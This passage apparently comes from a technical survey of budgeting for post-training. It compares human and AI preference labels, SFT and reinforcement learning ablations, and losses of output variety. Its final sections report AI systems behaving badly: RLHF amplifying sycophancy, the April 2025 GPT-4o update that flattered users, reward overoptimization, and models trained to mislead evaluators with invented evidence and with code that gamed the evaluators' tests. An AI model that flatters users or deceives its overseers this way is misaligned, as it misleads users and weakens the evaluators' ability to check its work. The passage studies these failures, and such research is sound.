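Human labels are more useful when they correct an AI labeler's mistakes. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to label every pair in a dataset, then trained a reward model on those labels. The reward model learns the patterns in easy cases, which GPT-4o mostly labels correctly. GPT-4o's label is more likely to be wrong when the reward model ranks the two responses in the opposite order or scores them almost equally.

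The method sends many of these doubtful pairs to people and reverses the labels the reward model disagrees with most strongly. It then trains a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, and the machine labels that look reliable. After about five rounds, the final reward model labels the whole dataset.

On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, people labeled 6% of the pairs, and accuracy on new comparisons rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. On Reddit summaries, labeling 7% of the pairs raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. The team then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on each set of labels.

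| Labels used for DPO | Win rate over SFT, helpful and harmless | Win rate over SFT, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The second and third rows use the same number of human labels, so choosing the pairs accounts for the difference. But choosing the pairs is not enough on its own, because accuracy barely improved when the team stopped repeating the human labels and kept the doubtful machine labels in the training data. This may partly explain why Banerjee and colleagues' mixtures failed, since they added human data without removing any of the machine's mistakes.

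The figures of 6 and 7% are probably too optimistic, because the researchers collected no new labels. They simulated annotators with the datasets' existing human labels, after training a reward model on all of them and reversing the 20 to 25% that contradicted its predictions. DPO on the altered labels gave better models, so many of the changes were probably corrections. But the changes also meant that the "human" labels were ones a reward model could learn to predict, and that the simulated annotators were unusually reliable on difficult pairs, where real annotators are least consistent.

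### Better labels instead of more labels

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, applied a similar idea on a far larger scale. They gathered 40 million public preference pairs, mostly machine-made, and used human labels to decide which to keep. In each of eight rounds, they identified human-labeled pairs that the current reward model got wrong, retrieved similar pairs from the pool, and had language models label these with human-labeled examples in the prompt. A final automatic stage kept or relabeled the remaining pairs, leaving 26 million. Their 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

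Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs hardly changed the reward model's score. When the team filtered with language models and a reward model but no human labels, scores leveled off at 74 to 75 after eight rounds, whereas the full method reached 83. Banerjee and colleagues found the same early plateau with much weaker judges.

How annotators worked mattered as much as whether they were involved. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. They raised it by 1.1 points when they had a description of what the user wanted and guidelines for that prompt, and by 3.2 points when they had search engines and language models to check facts and code. Annotators with these tools still judged the responses themselves, but with much more information.

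The labels themselves were inexpensive, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each, and each took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. Fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 a week for about nine months, or very roughly 100,000 in total. The paper's $50,000 example includes more data than that budget would buy. The 50,000 human labels cost $25,000 and the 500,000 machine labels cost the other $25,000, which leaves nothing for the several million automatically filtered pairs at a cent each.

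A better reward model also led to better policies. On four chat benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 33.2 after SFT. Reinforcement learning with one of the team's older reward models lowered this to 31.6, while the new one raised it to 40.9. Buying many poor comparisons can leave a model worse than it was after SFT.

### Spending the budget in stages

A team with $10,000 can wait to decide how to split it. It could first buy 1,000 demonstrations for $1,000, enough to avoid a cold start on most tasks, and use the model trained on them to generate 20,000 pairs of responses. Machine labels for these pairs would cost at most $400 at Banerjee and colleagues' prices.

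The team should next spend $670 testing the machine judge, by having two people each label the same 500 pairs at $0.67 per label. If the judge agrees with the two people about as often as they agree with each other, more human comparisons of this kind will probably add little, and the team can try better demonstrations or harder prompts instead. If it agrees clearly less often, people should relabel the doubtful pairs, with guidelines and tools for checking facts. Relabeling 7% of the 20,000 pairs would cost about $940, but the team should budget two or three times that, because real annotators will be less reliable than Xu and colleagues' simulated ones.

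This leaves at least $5,000 for later rounds, when the policy has changed and its new responses need fresh comparisons. Before each round, the team can train once with half of its demonstrations removed and once with half of its comparisons removed, then divide each loss in quality by the cost of the removed data. The next dollar is likely to improve quality more if the team spends it on the type of data with the larger result. If the two results are close, the current split is probably good enough. The team can run these tests on a smaller model from the same family, because *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* found that good splits for small models were also good for large ones.

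## What happens when either stage is left out

A team could save more by dropping one stage altogether. Researchers measure how this would affect quality with an ablation, in which they train the same model with and without one component and change nothing else. Few of the best-known examples of skipping a stage come close to this. Those models usually also differed from the ones they were compared with in the pretrained model, the data or the kind of reward, and any of these could explain a difference in quality.

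### A chat model from 1,000 demonstrations

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe the standard example of a good chat model without RLHF in *LIMA*. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on exactly 1,000 demonstrations. They chose 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit writing forum, and wrote most of the others themselves in a consistent style.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses with those of other chat models on 300 prompts. LIMA won or tied 65% of the time against DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. The workers preferred GPT-4's response the other 57% of the time.

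None of these four comparisons isolates the effect of RLHF, because each model started from a different pretrained model than LIMA did. The fifth model compared with LIMA started from the same one, LLaMA, and was fine-tuned on the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca dataset. LIMA beat it too, which is good evidence that a small, careful set of demonstrations can be more effective than a large one. But Zhou and colleagues never trained LIMA further on preference comparisons, so their study can't show how much that would have improved it.

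LIMA also had weaknesses. Its training data included only 13 examples of how to handle harmful requests, and it responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts. When a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbor's barking dog, LIMA recommended an antihistamine. In 6 of 10 test conversations, it failed to follow the user's request within three exchanges.

The team largely fixed the conversations by adding 30 example dialogues. The share of excellent responses rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Some problems that seem to come from skipping RLHF may therefore come from lacking the right demonstrations. The team also warns that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can still produce a weak response. Comparing the model's own responses seems better suited to that problem than adding demonstrations.

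Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it a style. The mathematics results from Raghavendra's team, described earlier, limit that conclusion, since a model trained on worked solutions learned to solve far more problems than one trained on LIMA's data.

### Distillation from a model that has had both stages

Fine-tuning on a stronger model's responses, known as distillation, makes a better case for SFT alone. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports the most direct comparison in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained two copies of the same pretrained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, one only with reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps and the other only with SFT on about 800,000 examples prepared for its reasoning model R1.

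| Training | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| SFT alone, on a stronger model's responses | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

The model trained with SFT alone scored highest on every test, but its demonstrations depended on reinforcement learning. About 600,000 of them were solutions to reasoning problems, generated by a much larger model that DeepSeek had already trained with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek sampled several solutions to each problem and kept only the correct ones.

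The SFT loss shows how a student can inherit the effects of training it never had. Let $\pi_T$ be the teacher's policy. When the teacher writes the demonstrations, the average loss on a prompt is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_T}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big) + H(\pi_T).$$

$H(\pi_T)$ is the teacher's entropy, which the student can't change, so the loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly. If the teacher is the best policy for the RLHF objective, meaning its SFT model reweighted by reward, a perfect student would copy the reweighted probabilities without using any reward scores. In the beach example, where RLHF raised the odds of the better summary about fivefold, the student would learn the new odds by imitation. Filtering can make the demonstrations more accurate than the teacher. If a teacher is right 75% of the time and the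 developer discards its mistakes, every remaining demonstration is correct.

Distillation can therefore move the second stage into the teacher's training, but someone still has to do it. DeepSeek says further progress may still require stronger pretrained models and more reinforcement learning. It also expects reinforcement learning to substantially improve its distilled models, but left that experiment to others.

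The results also cover only tasks with right answers, and skills transferred unevenly even on those. DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on competition mathematics to GPT-4o's 9.3%, but it trailed GPT-4o on science (33.8% to 49.9%) and programming (16.9% to 32.9%). DeepSeek reports no human comparisons of the distilled models' writing, so the results provide little evidence about whether an ordinary chat model could skip preference training.

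### Reinforcement learning that added almost nothing

*Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (Pandya, 2026) comes closer to a real ablation because it evaluates the same models before and after reinforcement learning. The models answer questions in English or Hindi from numbered passages and cite the passage that supports each claim. Six models, with 250 million to 7 billion parameters, went through translation training, SFT on English dialogues and SFT on dialogues in both languages. Reinforcement learning came last, with an automatic reward for accurate citations and consistency with the passages.

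The algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ with one another:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training makes a response more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. This last stage changed each of Pandya's four overall measures by at most 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1.

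Five of the six models already scored 0.98 for citations in English before reinforcement learning, so SFT had probably left little to improve. The sixth, a LLaMA model with 1 billion parameters, had stopped citing anything in English after the first round of dialogue SFT, and reinforcement learning didn't help it either. GRPO can strengthen a behavior only if some of the samples contain it, and the run produced only about 2,000 responses per model. If the LLaMA model cited a source once in 10,000 responses, the chance of getting even one citation would be about 18%.

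The high scores also hid a serious problem. Pandya removed the cited passages from the prompt, which should make the citations disappear if the model was using its sources. For Mistral 7B, 77% disappeared before any training, but none did after SFT. The model had learned to write citations without relying on the passages. The reward didn't test for this, so reinforcement learning wasn't set up to correct it.

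It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning worked as intended. For five of the six models, the average reward at the end of training was below its earlier peak. In the worst case, it fell from 1.78 to 0.48. Pandya suggests that the KL penalty may have been too strong or the run too short, and doesn't claim that the result holds generally. The result is a useful warning against adding reinforcement learning by default when SFT already produces the required format. Every reward was automatic, so the study doesn't test human comparisons.

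### Reinforcement learning without demonstrations

DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning when it trained R1-Zero. It applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, its pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. A response earned one reward for a correct final answer or code that passed its tests, and another for putting the reasoning between the required tags, so training didn't require worked solutions. The model wrote 16 responses to each question. If 4 of them were correct and all 16 followed the format, each correct response would get an advantage of $A_i = 1.73$ and each incorrect one $-0.58$.

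R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek had trained from the same pretrained model in the usual way, scored 39.2%. R1-Zero's responses also grew longer as it learned to check its work and try other approaches. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that demonstrations can hinder this kind of learning, because people writing solutions often leave out the steps where they reconsider or verify something.

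This could work only because the pretrained model already solved some problems. If it had a 15.6% chance of solving each problem, 93% of groups of 16 answers would contain at least one correct answer. At a 0.1% chance, fewer than 2% would, and most of the training would have no effect. DeepSeek's attempts with two of its smaller models failed for a similar reason. Their longer responses became repetitive without becoming more accurate. But the same approach worked on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in mathematics, so size isn't the only factor.

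Although R1-Zero skipped SFT, it was probably still trained on many worked answers during pretraining. DeepSeek acknowledges that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single response. The model followed precise instructions only 46.6% of the time, less often than the pretrained model it came from (58.6%). On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares chat responses with a reference, it won 24.7% of the time, compared with 70.0% for DeepSeek-V3. R1-Zero was rewarded for right answers and a simple format, and its responses fell short on most other things that users care about.

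R1-Zero provides strong evidence that a capable pretrained model can learn to reason without SFT. It provides little evidence about human comparisons, because an automatic check supplied nearly all the feedback. In the cold-start experiment described earlier, a much smaller model trained on comparisons without demonstrations ended up repeating a meaningless line. *LongWriter-Zero* skipped SFT more successfully for long-form writing, using language models as judges, but only when the model planned its text first.

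### Why DeepSeek restored the demonstrations

DeepSeek trained R1 to keep R1-Zero's reasoning ability without its faults. It collected thousands of R1-Zero's solutions and kept those that were correct and readable. Annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural style, a language model rewrote more of it to match, and people checked the results. DeepSeek says it did this mainly to improve users' experience. The usual order of the stages was partly reversed, because the demonstrations came from a model trained by reinforcement learning.

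DeepSeek published scores for each version leading up to R1. The instruction-following scores come from IF-Eval, a test whose requirements a program can check.

| Version | Training | AIME 2024 | Instruction following | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| Dev1 | SFT on thousands of demonstrations | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
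| Dev2 | Dev1, then reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| Dev3 | SFT of the pretrained model on 800,000 demonstrations | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | Dev3, then reinforcement learning on reasoning and preferences | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

A few thousand demonstrations were enough to make the model much better at following instructions. Dev3 matched R1-Zero in mathematics through distillation, using SFT alone. Its reasoning demonstrations were correct solutions from an earlier version trained with reinforcement learning.

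The final step is the most relevant to chat models. After SFT on 800,000 demonstrations, another round of reinforcement learning raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 25.5 points but math accuracy by only 1.7. This round rewarded correct answers throughout and added preference rewards in its last 400 steps. Reinforcement learning on reasoning alone had raised the win rate by less than 6 points between Dev1 and Dev2, so the preference rewards probably caused most of the improvement in chat.

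Some of this improvement may reflect what AI judges prefer. To train the preference reward model, DeepSeek-V3 compared 66,000 pairs of responses, using the prompt format of the ArenaHard benchmark. R1's ArenaHard score rose from 75.6% to 92.3% in the final round. People might have seen a smaller difference, but DeepSeek reports no human comparison of Dev3 with R1. DeepSeek also limited the preference rewards to a few hundred steps because R1 might otherwise have learned to exploit the reward model.

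DeepSeek concluded that its pipeline needed both stages. Where it had no reliable reward, as in much creative writing, it relied more on supervised data that people had helped to create. R1, which restored demonstrations to the training, scored lower than R1-Zero on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%) and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%). The demonstrations may not account for the whole difference, because DeepSeek had also added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly reduced performance.

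### What open recipes keep

The Allen Institute for AI publishes detailed training recipes that use SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. In *Tulu 3* (2024), the last stage improved an 8-billion-parameter model's scores on two mathematics tests and one instruction-following test. The team chose the final version partly by its scores on two of those three tests, so the gains may be slightly inflated. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the last stage helped at both model sizes it examined.

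*Olmo 3* (2025) reports gains at all three stages for its reasoning model, Think, but the size of the gains varies by task. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics was 56% after pretraining, 92% after SFT and 93% after all three stages. A team looking only at that test would see almost no reason to continue after SFT.

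The Olmo team also found that reinforcement learning helped more after DPO than directly after SFT. This affects how to measure the value of DPO. Let $Q$ be the quality of a model, with subscripts S, D and R for SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The finding is that

$$Q_{SDR} - Q_{SD} > Q_{SR} - Q_{S}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad Q_{SDR} - Q_{SR} > Q_{SD} - Q_{S}.$$

The inequality on the right means that DPO adds more to the full pipeline than it adds to SFT alone. Suppose SFT alone scores 60, SFT with DPO 63, SFT with reinforcement learning 66 and all three together 72. DPO adds 3 points after SFT, but removing it from the full pipeline loses 6. A team that tests DPO before the rest of its pipeline is in place could wrongly drop it.

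Keeping a preference stage doesn't require human comparisons. For many of Olmo 3's preference pairs, a model with 32 billion parameters wrote the preferred response and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected response. Nobody compared the two, on the assumption that the larger model's response would be better. A GPT model judged other pairs.

| Model | Source of demonstrations | Human comparisons | Machine comparisons | Verifiable rewards |
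|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | People | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 2 chat | People, then the model's own best responses | Yes | No | No |
| LIMA | People | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | None | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Models, with people editing and checking | No | Yes | Yes |
| Distilled R1 models | Models | No | No | Only to filter demonstrations |
| Olmo 3 Think | Two stronger models | No | Yes | Yes |
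| Olmo 3 Instruct | Several other models | No | Yes | Yes |

The general assistants from 2025 in this table were all trained on machine-generated preferences. Some human judgment probably still reaches them indirectly, because developers trained many of the judge and teacher models on human preferences. Training on machine-generated pairs can also produce unwanted behavior. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that Olmo 3's DPO stage more than doubled the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users. Pairs built from a large and a small model contributed more to this increase than pairs judged by GPT.

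Researchers can make such measurements because the Olmo team releases its data and a version of the model from every stage. Companies with the strongest models rarely publish anything comparable. Zhou and colleagues could only say that the products they compared with LIMA might have been trained on millions of user prompts. Common practice is therefore a poor guide to what each stage contributes. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that published projects increasingly combined the two methods between 2023 and 2025, but this trend doesn't show whether they needed both.

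### Performance on new problems

A stage may help on familiar tasks but not on new ones. Jiang and colleagues describe a relation between the two methods that suggests why SFT might generalize less well. The SFT gradient is the same as that of reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r_{\text{SFT}}(x,y) = \frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)},$$

where $y^*$ is the demonstration and the reward stays fixed while one takes the gradient. Only the exact demonstration earns anything, so a good paraphrase is worth as little as a false answer. The reward is also larger when the model finds the demonstration less likely. A demonstration with probability 0.01 earns 100, and one with probability 0.0001 earns 10,000. SFT may therefore put too much effort into unusual wording. One method that the survey covers counters this by multiplying each token's loss by the token's predicted probability.

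DeepSeek trained a pretrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model using only reinforcement learning, and it solved 22.3% of AIME problems from 2024 and 18.1% from 2025. The standard instruction-tuned version solved 7.9% and 4.6%. The 2025 contest took place after the pretrained model's release, so the advantage from reinforcement learning carried over to new problems, though of a familiar kind.

What a model learns from SFT can also carry over to new settings. After Pandya trained the smallest model to cite sources in English, its citation score in Hindi rose from 0.49 to 0.72. But when the LLaMA model later learned to cite sources in Hindi, it still didn't do so in English. LIMA responded at least adequately to 16 of 20 prompts unlike anything in its training data, compared with 44 of 50 in the main sample. None of these results supports a general rule that SFT memorizes while reinforcement learning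 generalizes.

### Variety in the responses

Post-training also tends to make a model's responses more alike. This can be harmful in brainstorming or fiction, and it leaves fewer distinct responses for best-of-n sampling to choose from. Kirk's group found that RLHF reduces variety both among responses to one prompt and across different prompts. Karouzos and colleagues cite this earlier work and use the Olmo 3 releases to trace where the variety is lost.

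They sampled 16 responses to each prompt on 15 tasks and converted each response into a vector $e_i$ that represents its meaning. Their main measure is the average distance between the 120 possible pairs:

$$D = \frac{1}{120}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\big).$$

The measure is zero when all the vectors point in the same direction. The table gives changes as percentages of the pretrained model's variety. Think and Instruct had the same kinds of training on different data, while RL-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

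| Version of Olmo 3 7B | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | No SFT | No DPO | −7% | 93% |

SFT caused the largest loss of variety in both lines that used it. A team that drops preference training to protect variety may therefore still lose it if its demonstrations are too similar. Think's demonstrations came from only two models, while Instruct's came from several, and Karouzos and colleagues attribute the different patterns mainly to this difference in data. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model that had already been through SFT, and recovered some of the variety that model had lost.

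On story prompts, Think used a wider range of phrases than the pretrained model, but its stories were much closer to one another in meaning, so varied wording can hide a loss of variety in content. Asking the model to answer without reasoning didn't restore the variety, so a developer can't rely on fixing the problem after training.

Some of the loss of variety is desirable, since a model that stops making mistakes gives fewer different answers. The researchers therefore also measured variety among correct responses only. On instruction following, 83% of the decline remained, so the model was mostly losing acceptable alternatives. On one programming test, only 38% remained, so most of the decline came from removing errors.

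RL-Zero shows that variety alone is a poor goal. It kept nearly all of the pretrained model's variety in fiction, but its stories beat the pretrained model's only about half the time, while Think's and Instruct's each did so over 97% of the time. RL-Zero's training did not reward good fiction, so it neither narrowed nor improved the stories. Language models judged the stories, and DPO used machine-generated preference pairs, so human comparisons might affect variety differently.

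### An ablation to run before dropping a stage

A team that already uses both stages can train five versions from the same pretrained model to find out what it would lose by dropping either stage. If the pipeline ends with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, every version should go through that step too, because the Olmo team's result shows that stages can affect one another.

| Version | Training | What it tests |
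|---|---|---|
| Full | SFT, then preference training | The current recipe |
| SFT only | The same SFT and nothing else | What preference training adds |
| More demonstrations | SFT with the comparison budget spent on demonstrations | Whether the money would do more good there |
| Picked responses | SFT, then more SFT on the responses that the reward model scores highest | Whether imitation can replace DPO or reinforcement learning |
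| Light SFT | A few hundred demonstrations, then preference training | How much SFT the model needs |

The version with more demonstrations matters because SFT alone uses fewer resources than SFT followed by preference training, which makes a comparison of only those two unfair. If the team has access to a stronger model, that model should write some of the added demonstrations. The team should also check that preference training raised the reward on prompts outside the training set. If the reward fell, as it did for most of Pandya's models, the run can't show that preference training is unnecessary, and the team should try a weaker KL penalty and a longer run before drawing conclusions.

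Annotators should compare the full version with each of the others on 1,000 prompts from real use, without knowing which is which. At $0.67 per comparison, the four sets cost about $2,700. The team must decide beforehand how large a loss it would accept, because failing to find a difference is not evidence that there is none. It can reuse the 55% threshold from the stopping procedure for demonstrations. If the full version wins 52% of the 1,000 comparisons, the 95% interval reaches just past 55%, so the team needs more comparisons before it drops the stage.

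Average preference can miss rare but serious failures, so the team also needs a separate set of sensitive or hostile prompts. LIMA gave safe responses to 24 of 30 prompts, which is compatible with a true safe-response rate from about 63% to 91%. Even if a model passes on all of 1,000 prompts, the team can conclude only that its failure rate is probably below 0.3%. The team should also measure how varied the model's responses are by sampling 16 for each of a few hundred prompts, including some unlike those in training.

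Developers who drop preference training because a stronger model writes the demonstrations need to retest that choice whenever the student performs nearly as well as its teacher. By then, more imitation adds little, and comparing the student's own responses may be useful again.

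## When human comparisons reward the wrong thing

Preference training depends on annotators picking the better response. Random mistakes mostly add noise, but if annotators consistently err in the same direction, the model learns their bias. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite earlier findings that people overlook subtle errors and approve flawed responses that are assertive, long or in agreement with the user. Training then optimizes for responses that score well, which can turn a slight bias among annotators into a strong habit in the model.

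### From a mild preference to a fixed habit

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data of several open reward models. When only one of the two responses used a list, annotators chose that response 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

Suppose a reward model learns the preference for lists exactly, the responses differ in nothing else, and the SFT model uses a list in 20% of its answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 65.5% preference corresponds to a reward difference of $\log(0.655/0.345) \approx 0.64$. The policy that maximizes the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of a list by $e^{0.64/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$, lists appear in 47% of answers. With $\beta = 0.1$, they appear in over 99%, even though annotators chose the response without a list about a third of the time.

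Reward models can also learn preferences that people don't have. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote responses to create pairs that differed mainly in one feature: length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Across the five features, people's choices correlated slightly negatively with the feature (−0.12), while a strong reward model's choices correlated positively (0.36). Reward models mostly agreed with people about lists, but they disagreed on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. In ordinary comparisons, these features appear alongside others that people do want, so a reward model can learn to reward the wrong one. Replacing people with AI judges wouldn't solve this. The language models in the study chose the more flattering response about 75 to 85% of the time, while people did so about half the time.

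### How agreement with the user grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference training makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief. Let $p$ be the SFT model's probability of agreeing with the user. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing responses and $m_0$ the same average over its correcting ones. The best policy changes the probability of agreement by

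$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z(x)}.$$

Agreement grows whenever $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. When the KL penalty is strong, this means that agreeing responses have the higher average reward. If the model almost never endorses the belief, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero because training has few agreeing responses to strengthen.

Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can create this gap in reward, and the strength of each preference matters as well as its direction. Suppose annotators choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. The average log-odds of choosing agreement are $(9\times 0.405 - 4.595)/10 \approx -0.09$, so correcting earns more reward on average even though annotators lean toward agreement in most pairs.

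To see how often reward models favor agreement, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistaken opinion to each. For every prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. As the theory predicts, increasing $n$ in best-of-$n$ sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

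Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the responses, since someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. They did not test this, but OpenAI had already had trouble with this kind of feedback.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company could see by Sunday, April 27 that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

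The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Tests before the release had mostly looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, and none of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy. The company released it because the trial users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a weak safeguard because it measured nearly the same thing as the new reward, which was whether people liked the responses.

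OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effects of the changes. Thumbs ratings also differ from comparisons by trained annotators, who judge other people's conversations and follow guidelines. The episode is therefore better evidence about training on users' reactions than about RLHF in general. It does show that a developer can run many evaluations and still miss a fault that users notice within days.

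### When the reward rises and quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton had measured a more general version of this problem several years earlier, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They wanted to know how far a developer can optimize for a reward model before the results get worse. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimized policies for the smaller models and checked the results with the gold one.

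The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the SFT model, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \gamma d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \gamma\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\gamma$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at best-of-20, for example, the gain would be gone by about best-of-10,000.

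This result limits the earlier calculation, in which picking from more responses always helped, even with a mediocre judge. That calculation assumed that the judge's errors were normally distributed and unrelated to a response's true quality. Gao and colleagues show that true quality would then keep rising, only more slowly than the reward. Because true quality fell, the reward model's errors must have broken that assumption, probably by being worse among the responses it scored highest. The KL penalty worked much like stopping training earlier, and did not improve the best quality the policy could reach at a given distance from the initial model.

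DPO has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO-style methods, with GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

More comparisons postpone the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that with $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in quality cannot exceed

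$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread in quality among responses and $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the ceiling on the gain by about 11% if $p=1$, or 20% if $p=0.01$. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, gains grew with the square root of $\log M$, much as the theory predicts.

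Aouad's team also used a large reward model in place of human judges. Both sets of experiments therefore measure how far a reward model departs from the judge it imitates, and they cannot show what happens when that judge is wrong.

### When people accept wrong answers

Wen and colleagues tested that case with human evaluators. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of similar size wrote programs. The team trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one based on people's judgments of such arguments and one based on general chat preferences. They had too few human judgments for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests. This imitated their evaluators, who typically wrote two or three simple tests.

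The evaluators then judged responses from before and after this training. They had 3 minutes for each answer and 10 minutes for each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts. The last two columns cover questions that the models got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Errors in human verdicts, before | After | Wrong responses accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
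| Questions, judgments of arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chat preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved, but evaluators approved their responses 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row, people did worse than chance. The question-answering model had learned to support wrong answers with consistent arguments and convincing invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

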